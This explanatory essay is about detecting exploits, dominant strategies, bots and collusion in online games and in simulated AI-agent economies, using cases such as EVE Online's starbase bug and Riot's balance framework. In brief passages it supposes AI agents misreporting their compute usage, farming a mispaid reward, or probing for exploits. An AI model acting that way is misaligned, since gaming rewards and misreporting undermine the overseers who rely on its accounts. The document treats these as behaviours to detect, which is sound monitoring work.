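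Wealth is very unequal even in honest economies. The richest tenth of SpaceMolt's players held about 90% of the wealth in February. In April they held 89%, up from 83% a month earlier, according to SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026). The developers attribute a fall in median wealth partly to a wave of new accounts that had only their starting credits. One of the richest agents had completed a quest that needed materials from five empires and gained a monopoly on dark matter. An alarm for the richest 1% would mostly flag players like this one. Comparing an account's wealth with its age and known income is more useful. In Prosperous Universe, the company behind the second attack was minutes old when it began trading enormous amounts of fuel.

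Prices are harder to interpret because they respond to almost everything. Koster, one of Ultima Online's designers, recalls in *The evolution of UO's economy* that the game's gold traded at a stable 200 coins to the dollar for years, starting about three months after launch. An update called Renaissance then made gold easier to collect and ended the robbery between players that had helped break up large hoards. Gold eventually lost about 99% of its value. Koster blames the new rules, but someone looking only at the exchange rate might have suspected a duplication bug.

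### The EVE Online starbase exploit

An exploit in EVE Online created valuable goods for years before CCP, the game's studio, noticed. It involved starbases, the structures in which players refine materials from moons. CCP Lilith (2009) presents the studio's full investigation in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*.

A starbase ran its production once an hour. A reactor turned one material into another, and a silo collected the output. Each reactor stored a marker showing whether it had run in the previous hour, and the silo could collect only if the marker was set. To save computing time, the software skipped any reactor with no incoming supply link, since a reactor without supplies could never start. But if a player cut the supply links of a running reactor, the software skipped it and never cleared the marker. The silo then collected a new batch every hour while the reactor consumed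 nothing.

CCP assumed that the exploit had been possible since starbases appeared in November 2004, but took longer to establish when players had begun to use it. *CCP Games on the extent and impact of EVE's starbase exploit* (Egan, 2008) reports that staff told EVE's elected player council on 14 December 2008 that they had evidence of its use from March of that year. Five days later, after restoring older databases, CCP moved the date back to January, according to *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (Svarthol, 2008). The final report traced small-scale use to before 2007. Without the old data, CCP would have underestimated the exploit's duration by more than a year.

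When CCP found the exploit, seven corporations (EVE's player companies) were running 232 faulty reactors at 178 starbases. CCP estimated that they had gained 6 to 12 trillion ISK in total. Players traded 2.5 to 3 trillion ISK on the market every day, so even the higher figure was less than five days' trade. The effect on individual goods was much larger. According to Egan, CCP roughly estimated that the exploit supplied 35% of the market for ferrogel, a material used in advanced ships.

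CCP's economists missed the exploit partly because the fake supply grew along with real demand. Trade in ferrogel had been rising at a similar rate since 2005. Its price had jumped in December 2007, when the Trinity expansion increased demand, so the decline that began in April 2008 could have been the market settling. Much of the output also never reached the market, because players used it in their own factories or traded it privately. The exploiters bought expensive items and traded in other minerals to hide what they were doing.

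CCP found that players had reported the bug twice in October 2005 and once in October 2007, but staff had treated each report as an isolated problem. They closed one after failing to reproduce the bug, and they filed the 2007 report as an exploit but never investigated it. The report that finally exposed the scheme went unread for five days, until 7 December 2008.

Once the programmers understood the fault, they could find every case with one database query that listed reactors with no incoming links that still reported output. A developer can run a more general version of this check without knowing the fault, by comparing the amount produced with the amount of material each recipe requires. A stock count of ferrogel alone might have balanced, because the game could have logged the free batches as ordinary production. If a recipe needs two units of ore for each unit of metal, and the logs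 show 1,000 units of metal made from 1,300 units of ore, then 350 units of metal were made without ore.

The market data also became clearer when CCP looked at individual goods and traders. Sales of ferrogel by the ten largest exploiters rose sharply from June 2008, while its price kept falling. After the news broke, the price of ships that needed the affected materials rose and stayed high, while the price of a missile launcher that did not need them rose briefly and fell back. Comparing goods in this way helps separate the effect of an exploit from a general change in prices.

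CCP banned 134 accounts and changed how it looked for exploits. Its research department had been studying general trends in markets that interested it, but now began using automated tools to detect anomalies in individual items. The studio also began to restructure how it handled exploit reports, and its testers started asking players for the steps to reproduce a bug if a report left them out.

### Keeping accounts for AI agents

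AI agents in a shared environment may trade a currency, computing time or points, and each needs a different check. The equation for gold should also hold for a currency. Economists who simulate whole economies use a related rule called stock-flow consistency. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) records all payments in a table with a column for each group of agents and a row for each kind of payment. Every payment has a payer and a recipient, so each row must sum to zero.

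*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes such accounts for 100 language-model agents that worked, shopped and managed businesses in a simulated Nepalese town. Money could enter only through a logged account for tourists' spending and leave only through a logged government account. The recorded total matched the sum of the agents' balances at all 41,328 hourly snapshots across 91 runs. A separate program in another programming language confirmed that the change in each agent's balance equalled the sum of its transactions.

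Two of that program's 19 checks often failed, both for harmless reasons. One compared a measure of inequality with a file that could be out of date. The other compared two counts of the tokens (units of text) that the models had processed. It failed in all 18 runs with gpt-oss-20b because only one count included malformed outputs. An environment that charges agents for computing time could have the same problem. Its developer has to decide whether failed work counts as spending, then check that the amount issued equals the amount used plus the amount left. The machines should measure the amount used, since an agent could misreport its own usage.

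Points don't need to balance, because a rule creates them, so the developer can instead recompute each award from the logged events. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, did this for AITRAP, a platform run by the first author on which 22 agents earn credits for contributing to chains of reasoning. They recomputed 382 tax entries, and all matched the published tax bands. But from 28 November 2026, the platform credited 100 for every type of contribution, although its published rules still listed amounts from 5 to 40. A stock count would not have revealed this, because the platform logged the larger payments too. An agent that noticed could have repeated whichever contribution took the least effort.

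Agents' failed actions are also worth logging. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a design for simulated economies in which the environment rejects and records any action that breaks a budget or inventory limit. Repeated attempts to spend money an agent does not have could be an early sign that it is searching for exploits, but they could also mean very little. In one run of the simulated town, the software refused 3,894 requests because agents were already in too many conversations, and the agents kept trying.

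Price alarms designed for human players may not suit AI agents. When Regmi and colleagues raised the number of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but agents changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices in town. Prices might have changed just as little if the extra money had been copied through an exploit. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which language-model sellers undercut one another until they sell below cost. A price crash that looks like the result of a flood of copied goods could therefore have an innocent cause.

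In the town, wealth would probably have been the better signal. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents, who still held 96.7% of it 311 simulated hours later, so copied money would probably have stayed where it appeared. The right alarm threshold depends on how long a world has been running. Within two weeks, 21% of agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking, and within twelve weeks 45% did. The threshold also depends on the model behind the agents, since replacing it increased this movement by 62%. A developer who changes models would have to measure normal behaviour again before relying on the old alarms.

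## Detecting dominant strategies in match results

Developers look for degenerate strategies in match results because checks of a game's accounts cannot find them. They usually start with win rates, but a win rate can look healthy while one strategy comes to dominate the game.

### Riot's thresholds for League of Legends

Riot Games has published unusually specific rules for deciding when something is too strong. In its game League of Legends, two teams of five players pick characters, known as champions, from a roster that had 148 of them by June 2020. Players can also ban champions from a match before it starts. Riot Games' */dev: Champion Balance Framework* (2019) sets separate limits for four groups of players:

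- Average, which covers everyone below the top 10% of the ranked ladder
- Skilled, the top 10% except for the very best
- Elite, the top 0.1%
- Professional, the five leading leagues

For the two large groups, Riot judges champions mainly by win rate, with a stricter limit for those that players often ban. In 2019, the average ban rate was about 7%. A champion banned less often than this counted as too strong in the Average group if it won more than 54.5% of its games. The limit was 52.5% for a champion with five times the average ban rate.

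To judge how strong a champion is in professional play, Riot looks at presence, the share of games in which someone picks or bans it. Riot trusts professionals' choices as a measure of strength because they know the game so well. Their win rates don't mean much because they play too few matches, at most about 200 on any one version of the game according to Riot Games' */dev: Balancing for Pro Play* (2020).

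Within a year, Riot lowered the win-rate limits for the Average and Skilled groups by half a percentage point because it had been strengthening champions more often than weakening them, which made the roster as a whole more powerful. According to Dot Esports' *Riot adjusting framework for how champions are considered overpowered*, Diana, a champion with a 53.7% win rate and a 23% ban rate, qualified as overpowered under the new limit but not under the old one.

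Riot made a bigger change to the Elite group, which it had judged by ban rates alone. This missed strong champions of kinds players seldom ban, as Dot Esports' *Riot is changing its criteria for how League champs are considered overpowered* reports. Riot added a win-rate limit and widened the group to the top 0.5% of players to get enough matches. It also loosened the limits for professional play, because weakening the professionals' favourites so often had frustrated everyone else without adding much variety.

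| Group | Too strong, 2019 | Too strong, 2020 | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Win rate above 54.5%, falling to 52.5% as the ban rate rises | Above 54%, falling to 52.5% | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled | Win rate above 54%, falling to 52% | Above 53.5%, falling to 52% or 52.5% | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite | Ban rate above 45% | Ban rate above 50%, or win rate above 54%, falling to 52.5% | Presence below 5%, later 7.5% |
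| Professional | Presence above 90% on one version, or 80% on two in a row | Above 95%, or 85% on two in a row | Presence below 5% |

DigiStatement's *League of Legends developers balance framework update* puts the lower end of the 2020 Skilled limit at 52%, but Dot Esports puts it at 52.5%. Players also misread the table. One counted 25 champions above 52.5% and concluded that Riot was due to weaken them all. A Riot developer replied, in a post collected by devtrackers.gg, that a win rate above 52.5% is not enough by itself, because the limit also depends on other figures such as the ban rate.

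The 2020 limits appear to be the latest full set that Riot has made public. Riot Games' */dev: Balance Framework Update* (2020) presented them in June, and the August post on professional play added stricter limits for the World Championship, at 90% and 80% presence. Riot's later *Balance Blog Collection* still refers readers to the June post. But Riot had warned in *Join Us for a Patch Cycle!* (2019) that the exact values might change, so the designers may well use different numbers today.

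### Why one group is enough

Riot treats a champion as too strong if it exceeds the limit in any one of four player groups, but as too weak only if it falls short in all four. Everyone plays the same version of the game, so a champion that dominates among beginners makes their matches unfair even if professionals do badly with it.

An average over all players could hide this. devtrackers.gg's *League of Legends Dev Tracker* records a player asking what would happen if the champion Garen won 55% of games in Bronze, a low rank, and 40% in Platinum and above. The mean of the two is 47.5%, so a developer who looked only at the mean would strengthen a champion that already wins too often in Bronze. A Riot developer answered that Riot would weaken Garen, and that such a wide gap would also make him a candidate for changes beyond ordinary balancing.

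The stricter test for weakness keeps Riot from strengthening champions who are weak only at some skill levels. Amumu, for example, does well among average players but rarely appears in professional matches. Riot accepts this because making him strong enough for professionals could make him far too strong for everyone else.

### A worked payoff matrix

Suppose a one-on-one game has three strategies. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of matches. The developer then adds D, which beats each of the other three 55% of the time. A payoff matrix shows how often the strategy in each row beats the strategy in each column:

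| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| D | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

When both players choose D, one of them has to lose, so D wins exactly half of these mirror matches. If D makes up a share *s* of all play and players meet at random, its overall win rate is 0.55(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*, or 0.55 − 0.05*s*. D wins nearly 55% of its matches while it is rare, 52.5% when it makes up half of all play, and only 50.5% when it makes up 90%.

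A developer who watched only this number would think the problem was going away just as it became severe. If A, B and C share the remaining play equally, each now wins 45.5% of its matches, so the developer might even conclude that all three are weak and start strengthening them.

Two other figures show D's dominance. Its usage is 90%, and its non-mirror win rate, which excludes matches between two D players, stays at 55% however popular D becomes. League's ranked matches have no mirrors, because only one team can have a given champion, but presence still matters there. Riot aims for no champion to reach 100% presence at the World Championship, as Pantheon did in 2019.

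Win rate and pick rate need to be read together. Riot Games' */dev: Balance Framework Update* for Wild Rift, the mobile version of League, describes a champion who wins 55% of games in an unusual position, but players pick him there only 0.01% of the time. Riot would probably leave that champion unchanged. In the main game, players pick Yasuo and Lee Sin often whether or not they are strong, so Riot ignores pick rates except at the highest levels of play.

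A developer can also use the matrix to estimate where play will settle. An equilibrium is a mix of strategies in which no player can do better by switching. Without D, the equilibrium is a third each of A, B and C, because every strategy wins half its matches against that mix. When D is available and wins 55% of its matches against each of the others, the only equilibrium is for everybody to play D. Anyone who switches to A, B or C wins 45% of their matches.

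Now suppose the developer weakens D so that it wins only 48% of matches against each of the others. When almost everyone plays D, a player who switches to A wins 52% of matches against them, so players start to leave D. As they leave, A, B and C meet each other more often and the three-way cycle matters again. At the new equilibrium, a third of players use each of A, B and C, as they did before D arrived. D wins only 48% of matches against that mix, so it disappears.

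This calculation can pick out an advantage that few players would notice. If D won 50.5% of its matches against each of the others, the only equilibrium would still be for everyone to play D. The calculation also doesn't show how players would reach an equilibrium, and they may keep switching strategies around the cycle for a long time without settling. The matrix contains only strategies that somebody has already played, so a developer still needs exploiter agents to look for new ones.

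### Why a single rating cannot show a cycle

A full matrix takes a lot of data, so developers and researchers often give each player or agent a single rating instead. The best-known system is Elo, which comes from chess. It predicts that player *i* beats player *j* with probability 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*r*<sub>j</sub> − *r*<sub>i</sub>)/400</sup>), where *r*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>j</sub> are their ratings. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated about 70 points higher than the opponent has a 60% chance.

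In the three-way cycle, A would need to be 70 points above B, B 70 above C, and C 70 above A. That would put A about 210 points above itself, which is impossible, so Elo gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for every match.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows the same failure with real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a network to estimate who is winning won 70% of its games against a version that used a network to suggest moves. The second version beat the program Zen every time, but Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues then used multidimensional Elo, which gives each program a few extra numbers to describe its part in cycles, and predicted the right favourite in all three.

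Copies distort ratings too. Suppose someone enters a second copy of C in a tournament with A, B and C, and everyone plays everyone else equally often. B, which beats C, now wins 53.3% of its matches on average, while A falls to 46.7%. B looks like the best strategy although nothing about the game has changed. This is a practical problem with AI agents because they are easy to copy.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with cycles and copies. They imagine a game in which two people each choose an agent to play for them, and they calculate its equilibrium from the table of results. Each agent's score is its average result against the equilibrium mix. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads play most evenly. With two copies of C, the mix is a third A, a third B and a sixth for each copy, and all four agents tie. With D at 55%, the mix is all D, and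 A, B and C score below it.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied Nash averaging to ten trained teams of simulated football players. The method gave weight to three teams, which formed a cycle. The first team won or drew 59.7% of its games against the second, and the second won or drew 71.1% against the third. A plain rating would have ranked these teams and hidden the cycle.

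Nash averaging has weaknesses of its own. A tiny change in the results can move the equilibrium abruptly, as when D goes from just above 50% to just below it. The scores also depend on which agents researchers choose to include. When researchers use the method to compare agents on many tasks, the scores may depend on only a few of those tasks, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out. That paper uses voting methods instead. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes applying this approach to 57 Atari games, where each game is a voter that ranks the agents by their scores and a voting rule combines the 57 rankings.

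AlphaRank is another alternative, which treats the whole tournament as a game between strategies. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) first rated its agents with Elo, then added AlphaRank because Elo cannot represent loops.

In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) go further and estimate a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of task or a group of users. Each context then has its own set of winners, rather than one winner overall. Their method also corrects for missing comparisons, since people have usually compared only some of the agents in each context. They developed it for human judgements of AI systems, but a game developer could treat each skill group as a context, much as Riot does with its limits.

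### Measuring lost variety

A developer may also want one number for how much variety players have lost. Counting the options in use is a poor measure because a strategy tried once counts as much as a favourite. At the 2019 World Championship, teams picked or banned 62% of League's champions at least once, but only 41% were picked or banned in at least 5% of games. Riot now aims for 45% of champions to reach that 5% threshold.

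A few picks can dominate even when teams use many different ones. Teams at the 2026 World Championship picked more than 100 champions. But Nocturne and Vi still had an overwhelming presence after Riot's adjustments, according to the lead gameplay designer's review of the tournament, reported by Iida (飯田, 2026) in *恒例の“皇帝”は不在も*.

Entropy, a measure from information theory, takes account of how much players use each strategy. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of play that goes to strategy *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of strategies, which is easier to read. When A, B and C each have a third of play, the effective number is 3. When D has 90% and the other three share the rest equally, it is about 1.5, although players still use four strategies.

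A sudden drop in entropy is a good reason to look at the matrix, but it does not prove that a strategy is too strong, because players may be copying a famous streamer. Entropy can also be too high if the developer counts two nearly identical strategies separately, and it stays high while few players know about a degenerate strategy.

*Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games* (2024) measures what the rules allow rather than what players currently choose. Its Top-D Diversity measure counts the team line-ups close enough in strength to the best that players would still be willing to use them, with the designer setting the acceptable gap. Another measure, Top-B Balance, accounts for which line-ups counter which, so it can count a line-up that loses to most opponents but beats an important one. If these counts are high while entropy is low, the game probably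 has good alternatives that players are ignoring.

### Errors in match data

Many apparent differences between strategies are due to chance. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.98/√*n*, where *n* is the number of matches. A developer needs (0.98/0.02)<sup>2</sup>, or about 2,400 matches, to reduce it to 2 percentage points. With that many matches, the developer would still miss a strategy with a true win rate of 52% about half the time. With 4,900 matches, the developer would detect it about 80% of the time. If the true win rate is 55%, about 400 matches are enough to detect the advantage about half the time.

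The margin of error is 7 points even for a champion that appears in all 200 of Riot's professional matches. It takes 240,000 matches to collect 2,400 results for a strategy that appears in 1% of them. A developer who checks many options will also get false alarms. If all 148 champions were balanced, about four would still look too strong at this level of confidence.

Measuring every pairing is harder still. A one-on-one game with 148 characters has 10,878 pairings, so playing 2,400 matches of each would take about 26 million matches. A dominant strategy adds to the difficulty by making pairings without it rare. If D makes up 90% of picks and the other strategies share the rest equally, A meets B in only one match out of 450. A developer who wants to know whether the old cycle would return without D may have to use results from before D took over.

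Skilled players also tend to choose strong options, which makes those options look even stronger. Suppose good players win 55% of their matches whatever they use, and weak players win 45%. A strategy that gets 80% of its use from good players will show a 53% win rate even if it gives no advantage. Ranked ladders can cause the opposite error and hide a real advantage, because a player who benefits from D moves up until the opponents are good enough to hold them to 50%. Comparing the same player's results with different strategies over a short period reduces both errors.

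Specialists may affect a champion's win rate less than players think. Matthew Leung-Harrison, League's lead gameplay designer, studied the effect for a year and a half, according to Mein-MMO's *LoL developer says*. He found that specialists made up about 15% of the players of a champion such as Yasuo, while 30–40% of a champion's players had 15 games or fewer with it. The beginners' losses roughly cancelled out the specialists' wins. The largest exception was Katarina, whose specialists raised her win rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

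Inexperience matters more when an option is new. Players do not yet know how to use it, so it can look weak at first and become too strong later. Riot therefore exempts new and reworked champions from its usual limits for about a month. A new strategy can also look too strong because opponents have not yet learned to play against it. After an international tournament in 2026, many teams began putting spell-casting champions in the bottom lane, where teams usually send a marksman. Leung-Harrison told RFT.GG in *Riot Phroxzon* that this spread quickly for two or three weeks, until teams got better at countering it. Among ordinary players, these champions had high win rates partly because they were easy to use, so beginners did better with them than with a marksman.

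The results also depend on what the developer counts as a strategy. At the 2017 World Championship, an item called Ardent Censer led almost every team to build its play around protecting one damage-dealing champion. Statistics for each champion would show the item's effect on several champions but not that the item caused it. They may also miss a tactic that many champions can use, such as a lane swap, in which players trade their usual parts of the map.

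The software that records AI agents' moves can introduce errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same work after a check of the raw records showed that the software had recorded default values as if the models had chosen them. One of the original findings came from a zero silently inserted during the analysis. Models that reason at length are especially likely to have defaults recorded for them, because they can reach their output limit before giving a move. If the software fills in the same default each time, that move will look like a popular strategy.

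### Rating a population of AI models

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, now run matches between language models. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report on 147,015 matches between 39 models in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. They combine the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same kind of prediction as Elo but fits all the results at once, and they give each game equal weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 424 and GPT-6 Luna last with 78. That gap implies that Carbon would win about 88% of matches between them.

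Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes each model has one strength across all opponents and games. That assumption is clearly misleading for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost the same rating in the first release (247 and 243). Opus won their matchups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and beat Opus at poker by 118 matches to 82. The researchers therefore also publish a ranking for each game and a profile of each model's skills. The overall order seems fairly robust, since six other ways of combining the games gave similar rankings and kept at least four of the top five models.

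It is harder to tell whether the models form cycles within a single game. In seven of the ten games, the researchers limited each pair of models to at most 40 matches for practical reasons. With 40 matches, the margin of error on a win rate is about 15 percentage points. A cycle with 60% win rates, like the one between A, B and C, needs nearly 100 matches per pair to show up clearly.

The scheduling software also cuts back on matches between two models once their ratings make the likely winner clear. This reduced the number of matches by 62% compared with a fixed schedule. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played about 96% of the 40 matches allowed, so a cycle among closely rated models would still get nearly full coverage. Pairs 500 or more points apart played only 15.5%, or about six matches. If a weak model had found a trick that worked against one much stronger opponent, those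 six matches might be the only direct evidence of it.

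## Detecting automated players, colluding groups and hidden use of a bug

Some exploits leave both a game's currency records and its win rates looking normal. A program that hunts monsters all night earns gold through the game's normal mechanics, and every coin appears in the logs. Two teams that secretly agree not to attack each other can both finish a match with believable results. If a coach can see where the opposing players are, the match statistics show only that the coach's team made good decisions, because the coach makes no moves.

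Developers find automated players, colluding groups and hidden use of a bug by comparing a player's actions over time, comparing accounts with one another, or working out what a player could have known.

### Repetitive behaviour

A bot is a program that plays a game in place of a person. In online role-playing games, many bots repeat a profitable routine to collect gold and items, which their owners sell for real money. In *You Are a Game Bot!* (2016), Lee, Woo and colleagues measured this repetition in three games from the Korean publisher NCSOFT: Lineage, Aion, and Blade & Soul.

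The researchers divided each character's week into five-minute intervals and counted how often each kind of event occurred in each one. In a game with four kinds of event, an interval's counts might be (0, 1, 1, 3). For each interval, they took the cosine of the angle between this list and a list of ones, which in this example is 5/(2√11), or about 0.75. If *σ* is the standard deviation of these cosines over the week, the character's self-similarity is *H* = 1 − *σ*/2. A character with cosines of 0.75, 0.95, 0.87 and 0.50 scores about 0.92, while one that does the same things in every interval scores 1.

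The measure is crude. The lists (0, 1, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 1, 0) have the same cosine, so a player who switches from fighting to trading can look repetitive, as can a character that stands idle. Lee and colleagues therefore added 13 other measures, such as the character's level and hours of play.

To provide reliable examples, NCSOFT's game masters, staff who can watch a character without being seen, observed a random sample of characters. At least two game masters had to agree on each case, and they labelled 650 bots and 549 people. Using self-similarity alone, the system scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen person 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the game. Adding the other measures raised this to between 94% and 99%. NCSOFT used the system to ban more than 15,000 bot users.

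It missed many bots on one new server that played for less than 10 hours a week, compared with about 160 for the average bot. Gold on that server sold for at least ten times the usual price, so even short sessions were profitable. But these bots still had to hand over what they collected, and their trades formed a star, in which many characters sent goods to a few in the middle.

### Trades, parties and movement

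Developers can look for such shapes by drawing a network in which each point is a character and each line is a trade. *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2018) did this with about 6 million trades in Lineage. It used an algorithm to find communities whose members trade mostly with one another, sorted the communities by shape, and checked how many members NCSOFT had banned for using bots.

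| Shape of community | Share of traders | Members banned for using bots |
|---|---|---|
| One giant community | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Large stars | 37.0% | 65.6% |
| Small stars | 33.4% | 23.0% |
| Chains | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Small, isolated groups | 3.8% | 7.6% |

The large stars were mostly gold-farming groups, which collect virtual goods to sell for real money. Traders formed the chains to avoid a duty that Lineage charged on characters that used shops more than 40 times in a week. A trader who reached the limit passed all their stock to another character, who carried on trading and later passed it back. Each character stayed within the limit, so only the transfers between them showed that the group was avoiding the duty. Few of these traders had been banned for botting, because they were not doing what NCSOFT was looking for. A developer who judged the method only by past bans would have concluded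 that the chains were harmless.

*Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2016) separates the members of gold-farming groups in Aion by role. Farmers collect gold and goods, merchants sell the goods, and bankers hold the money and sell it to other players. Members often give each other money or items for nothing in return, which ordinary players rarely do. Kwon and colleagues started from a few characters whose trades were clearly abnormal, then added characters that often traded with them or shared their network connections. Over 12 weeks, bans did not stop the groups from recruiting new farmers. Banning the bankers did more damage, but a search for repetitive play would tend to miss them because they hardly play.

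NCSOFT now also looks for characters that move together. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has used since late 2024 and now runs in seven games. The system records each character's position once a minute, turns the day's route into a list of numbers, and groups characters whose lists are very similar. It flags only groups of four or more, because one person can hardly control that many characters for long.

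At its usual strict setting, the system grouped 1,829 of 44,469 characters in one game and 1,966 of 45,720 in another. Using its internal criteria, NCSOFT confirmed 91% of the groups in the first game and 85% in the second. A looser setting grouped about three times as many characters, but the confirmed share fell to 84% and 80%. The company keeps the strict setting because the work of handling false accusations outweighs the benefit of catching more characters.

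These percentages may be somewhat generous, because the internal criteria include how consistently a group behaves, which overlaps with what the system looks for. They also don't measure how many bots the system misses. Trades provide more independent evidence. In many of the groups, members had bought items at suspiciously high prices, a common way to hand over gold. At least two members had paid the same account in 79–81% of those groups in the first game and 70–75% in the second, compared with 1–2% and 17–18% of random groups of the same size.

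Players can collude without trading anything. Greige (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Competitive Multiplayer Games*, studied a game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Some opposing teams were cooperating to reach the top places together. Greige compared pairs of opponents by how close together they started and finished, how often they met, and whether they had been teammates before. Teammates start about 1,900 of the game's distance units apart on average, while opponents start about 31,000 apart, so opponents who repeatedly start as close as teammates have probably arranged it.

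An algorithm called an isolation forest then ranked the pairs by how unusual they were. It repeatedly splits the data at random values until each pair is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual pairs. The game's designers judged that 14 of the 20 most unusual pairs in one dataset were probably colluding, and they confirmed 16 of the top 20 in another.

Checking many pairs produces false alarms, just as checking many League champions does. Of the 190 possible pairs of places, 9 are adjacent places in the top ten, so two random teams finish this way in 4.7% of matches. Greige calculates that the chance of them doing so in exactly three matches out of five is about 0.00094. But one of the datasets contained 347,890 pairs of opponents. If each pair had played five matches, about 330 of them would have done so by luck. Good teams also finish near the top more often than random ones, which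 would add more false alarms.

### Classifiers with human review

Valve combined a neural network with human reviewers to detect cheating in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. Experienced players watched recordings of suspicious matches and decided whether the suspect had cheated. Valve trained the network on their verdicts and on data about how players aimed. The network sent cases to the same reviewers and did not ban anyone itself. John McDonald, a programmer at Valve, said in a 2018 talk that reviewers convicted 15–30% of the suspects that players had reported and 80–95% of those that the network had submitted.

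This made much better use of the reviewers' time. But a network trained on their verdicts also learns their blind spots. If reviewers cannot recognise a kind of cheating in a recording, the network is trained on examples of it labelled "innocent". Developers can reduce this problem by also sending reviewers some randomly chosen matches and by adding cases they have confirmed in other ways to the training data.

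A language model can do some of the reviewing. Son and Kim (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs*, tested this in three mobile games with about 200,000 daily players each. Their system measured how long each character took to reach each level, up to level 50, and grouped characters with nearly identical times. GPT-4o then reviewed the times in each group and removed from the group any character that seemed to be played by a person. Human moderators were to make the final decision with the help of a chart of each character's progress.

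GPT-4o cut the average number of flagged characters from 92 to 50 a day in the first game, from 72 to 47 in the second and from 130 to 84 in the third. The characters left in each group also shared more login details, which suggests that the removals were mostly sensible. But Son and Kim did not check how many of the removed characters were really people, so some may have been bots.

Classifiers can also compare an account's recent behaviour with its earlier matches. *You Are Not My Teammate* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a method for measuring this difference in League of Legends. Lee and Kim found that they could distinguish behaviour within one account from behaviour across different accounts, so a sudden change may mean that somebody else is playing. It could also mean that the owner is learning a new role, which is another reason to have a person review the case.

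### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector accuses mostly innocent players if guilty ones are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a game's 1,000,000 accounts belong to colluders. A detector catches 95% of colluders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders | 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Innocent players | 995,000 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,700 |

Only 4,750 of the 14,700 flagged accounts, or about 32%, belong to colluders. If the developer automatically banned every flagged account, it would punish about two innocent players for every colluder.

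The same detector's flags would be correct much more often in a game with many bots. *Game bot detection using user behavioral characteristics* (Kang and colleagues, 2016) uses data on 49,739 Aion characters that played for more than three hours during 88 days in 2010. NCSOFT had identified 7,702 of them, about 15%, as bots. A detector with the same error rates would correctly flag about 7,317 bots and wrongly flag about 420 people, so 95% of its flags would be correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector's flags will be as reliable in another game, or for colluders instead of bots, without estimating how common the offence is.

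To make 95% of collusion accusations correct, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.025%, or one innocent player in 4,000. Measuring a rate that low requires a very large sample. In a test on 1,000 innocent players, a detector with that rate would usually flag none, but so would one with twice the rate.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors differ from those of the first. With the same error rates and independent errors, it would leave about 4,513 colluders and 100 innocent players accused, so 98% of the accusations would be correct. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same data. GPT-4o received the same levelling times as the system it was reviewing, so it had no new evidence that could clear an unusually efficient player. Trade records or login details would have been more independent evidence.

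Human review is practical if the list is short. Greige reports that designers needed about three minutes to check a clear case of collusion and longer for an ambiguous one. At three minutes each, the 14,700 flagged accounts would take 735 hours. Developers can start with the highest scores, where the share of guilty players is usually greater, and leave the rest until more evidence appears. Player reports also need checking. Designers of the game that Greige studied estimated that it had about 500 colluders a month but received around 2,000 reports of collusion.

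Automatic penalties are reasonable only when the developer has good evidence that false alarms are extremely rare, or when the penalty is mild and easy to reverse. Withholding a prize while somebody reviews the match, for example, does much less harm than a permanent ban. Staff also need to be able to explain a penalty to a player who appeals, and Kim and colleagues use movement records partly because staff can show what the accused characters did.

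### Working out what a player could have known

Use of information that a player should not have is harder to detect than repetitive play, because good guesses can look the same. In professional Counter-Strike, coaches were supposed to see only what their own players could see. A bug sometimes left a coach's camera at a fixed point on the map, which let the coach watch opponents and warn the team. Winning a few more rounds would not prove that a coach had used the bug, since the team might have been well prepared.

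Stored match recordings included the coach's view, so once investigators knew about the bug, they could search old matches for cameras in places where they should not have been. In September 2020, the Esports Integrity Commission, which investigates cheating in professional gaming, sanctioned 37 coaches. Because the bug could also occur by accident, a misplaced camera did not prove that a coach had used what it showed. Investigators therefore had to consider how long the bug had lasted and what the coach had done about it.

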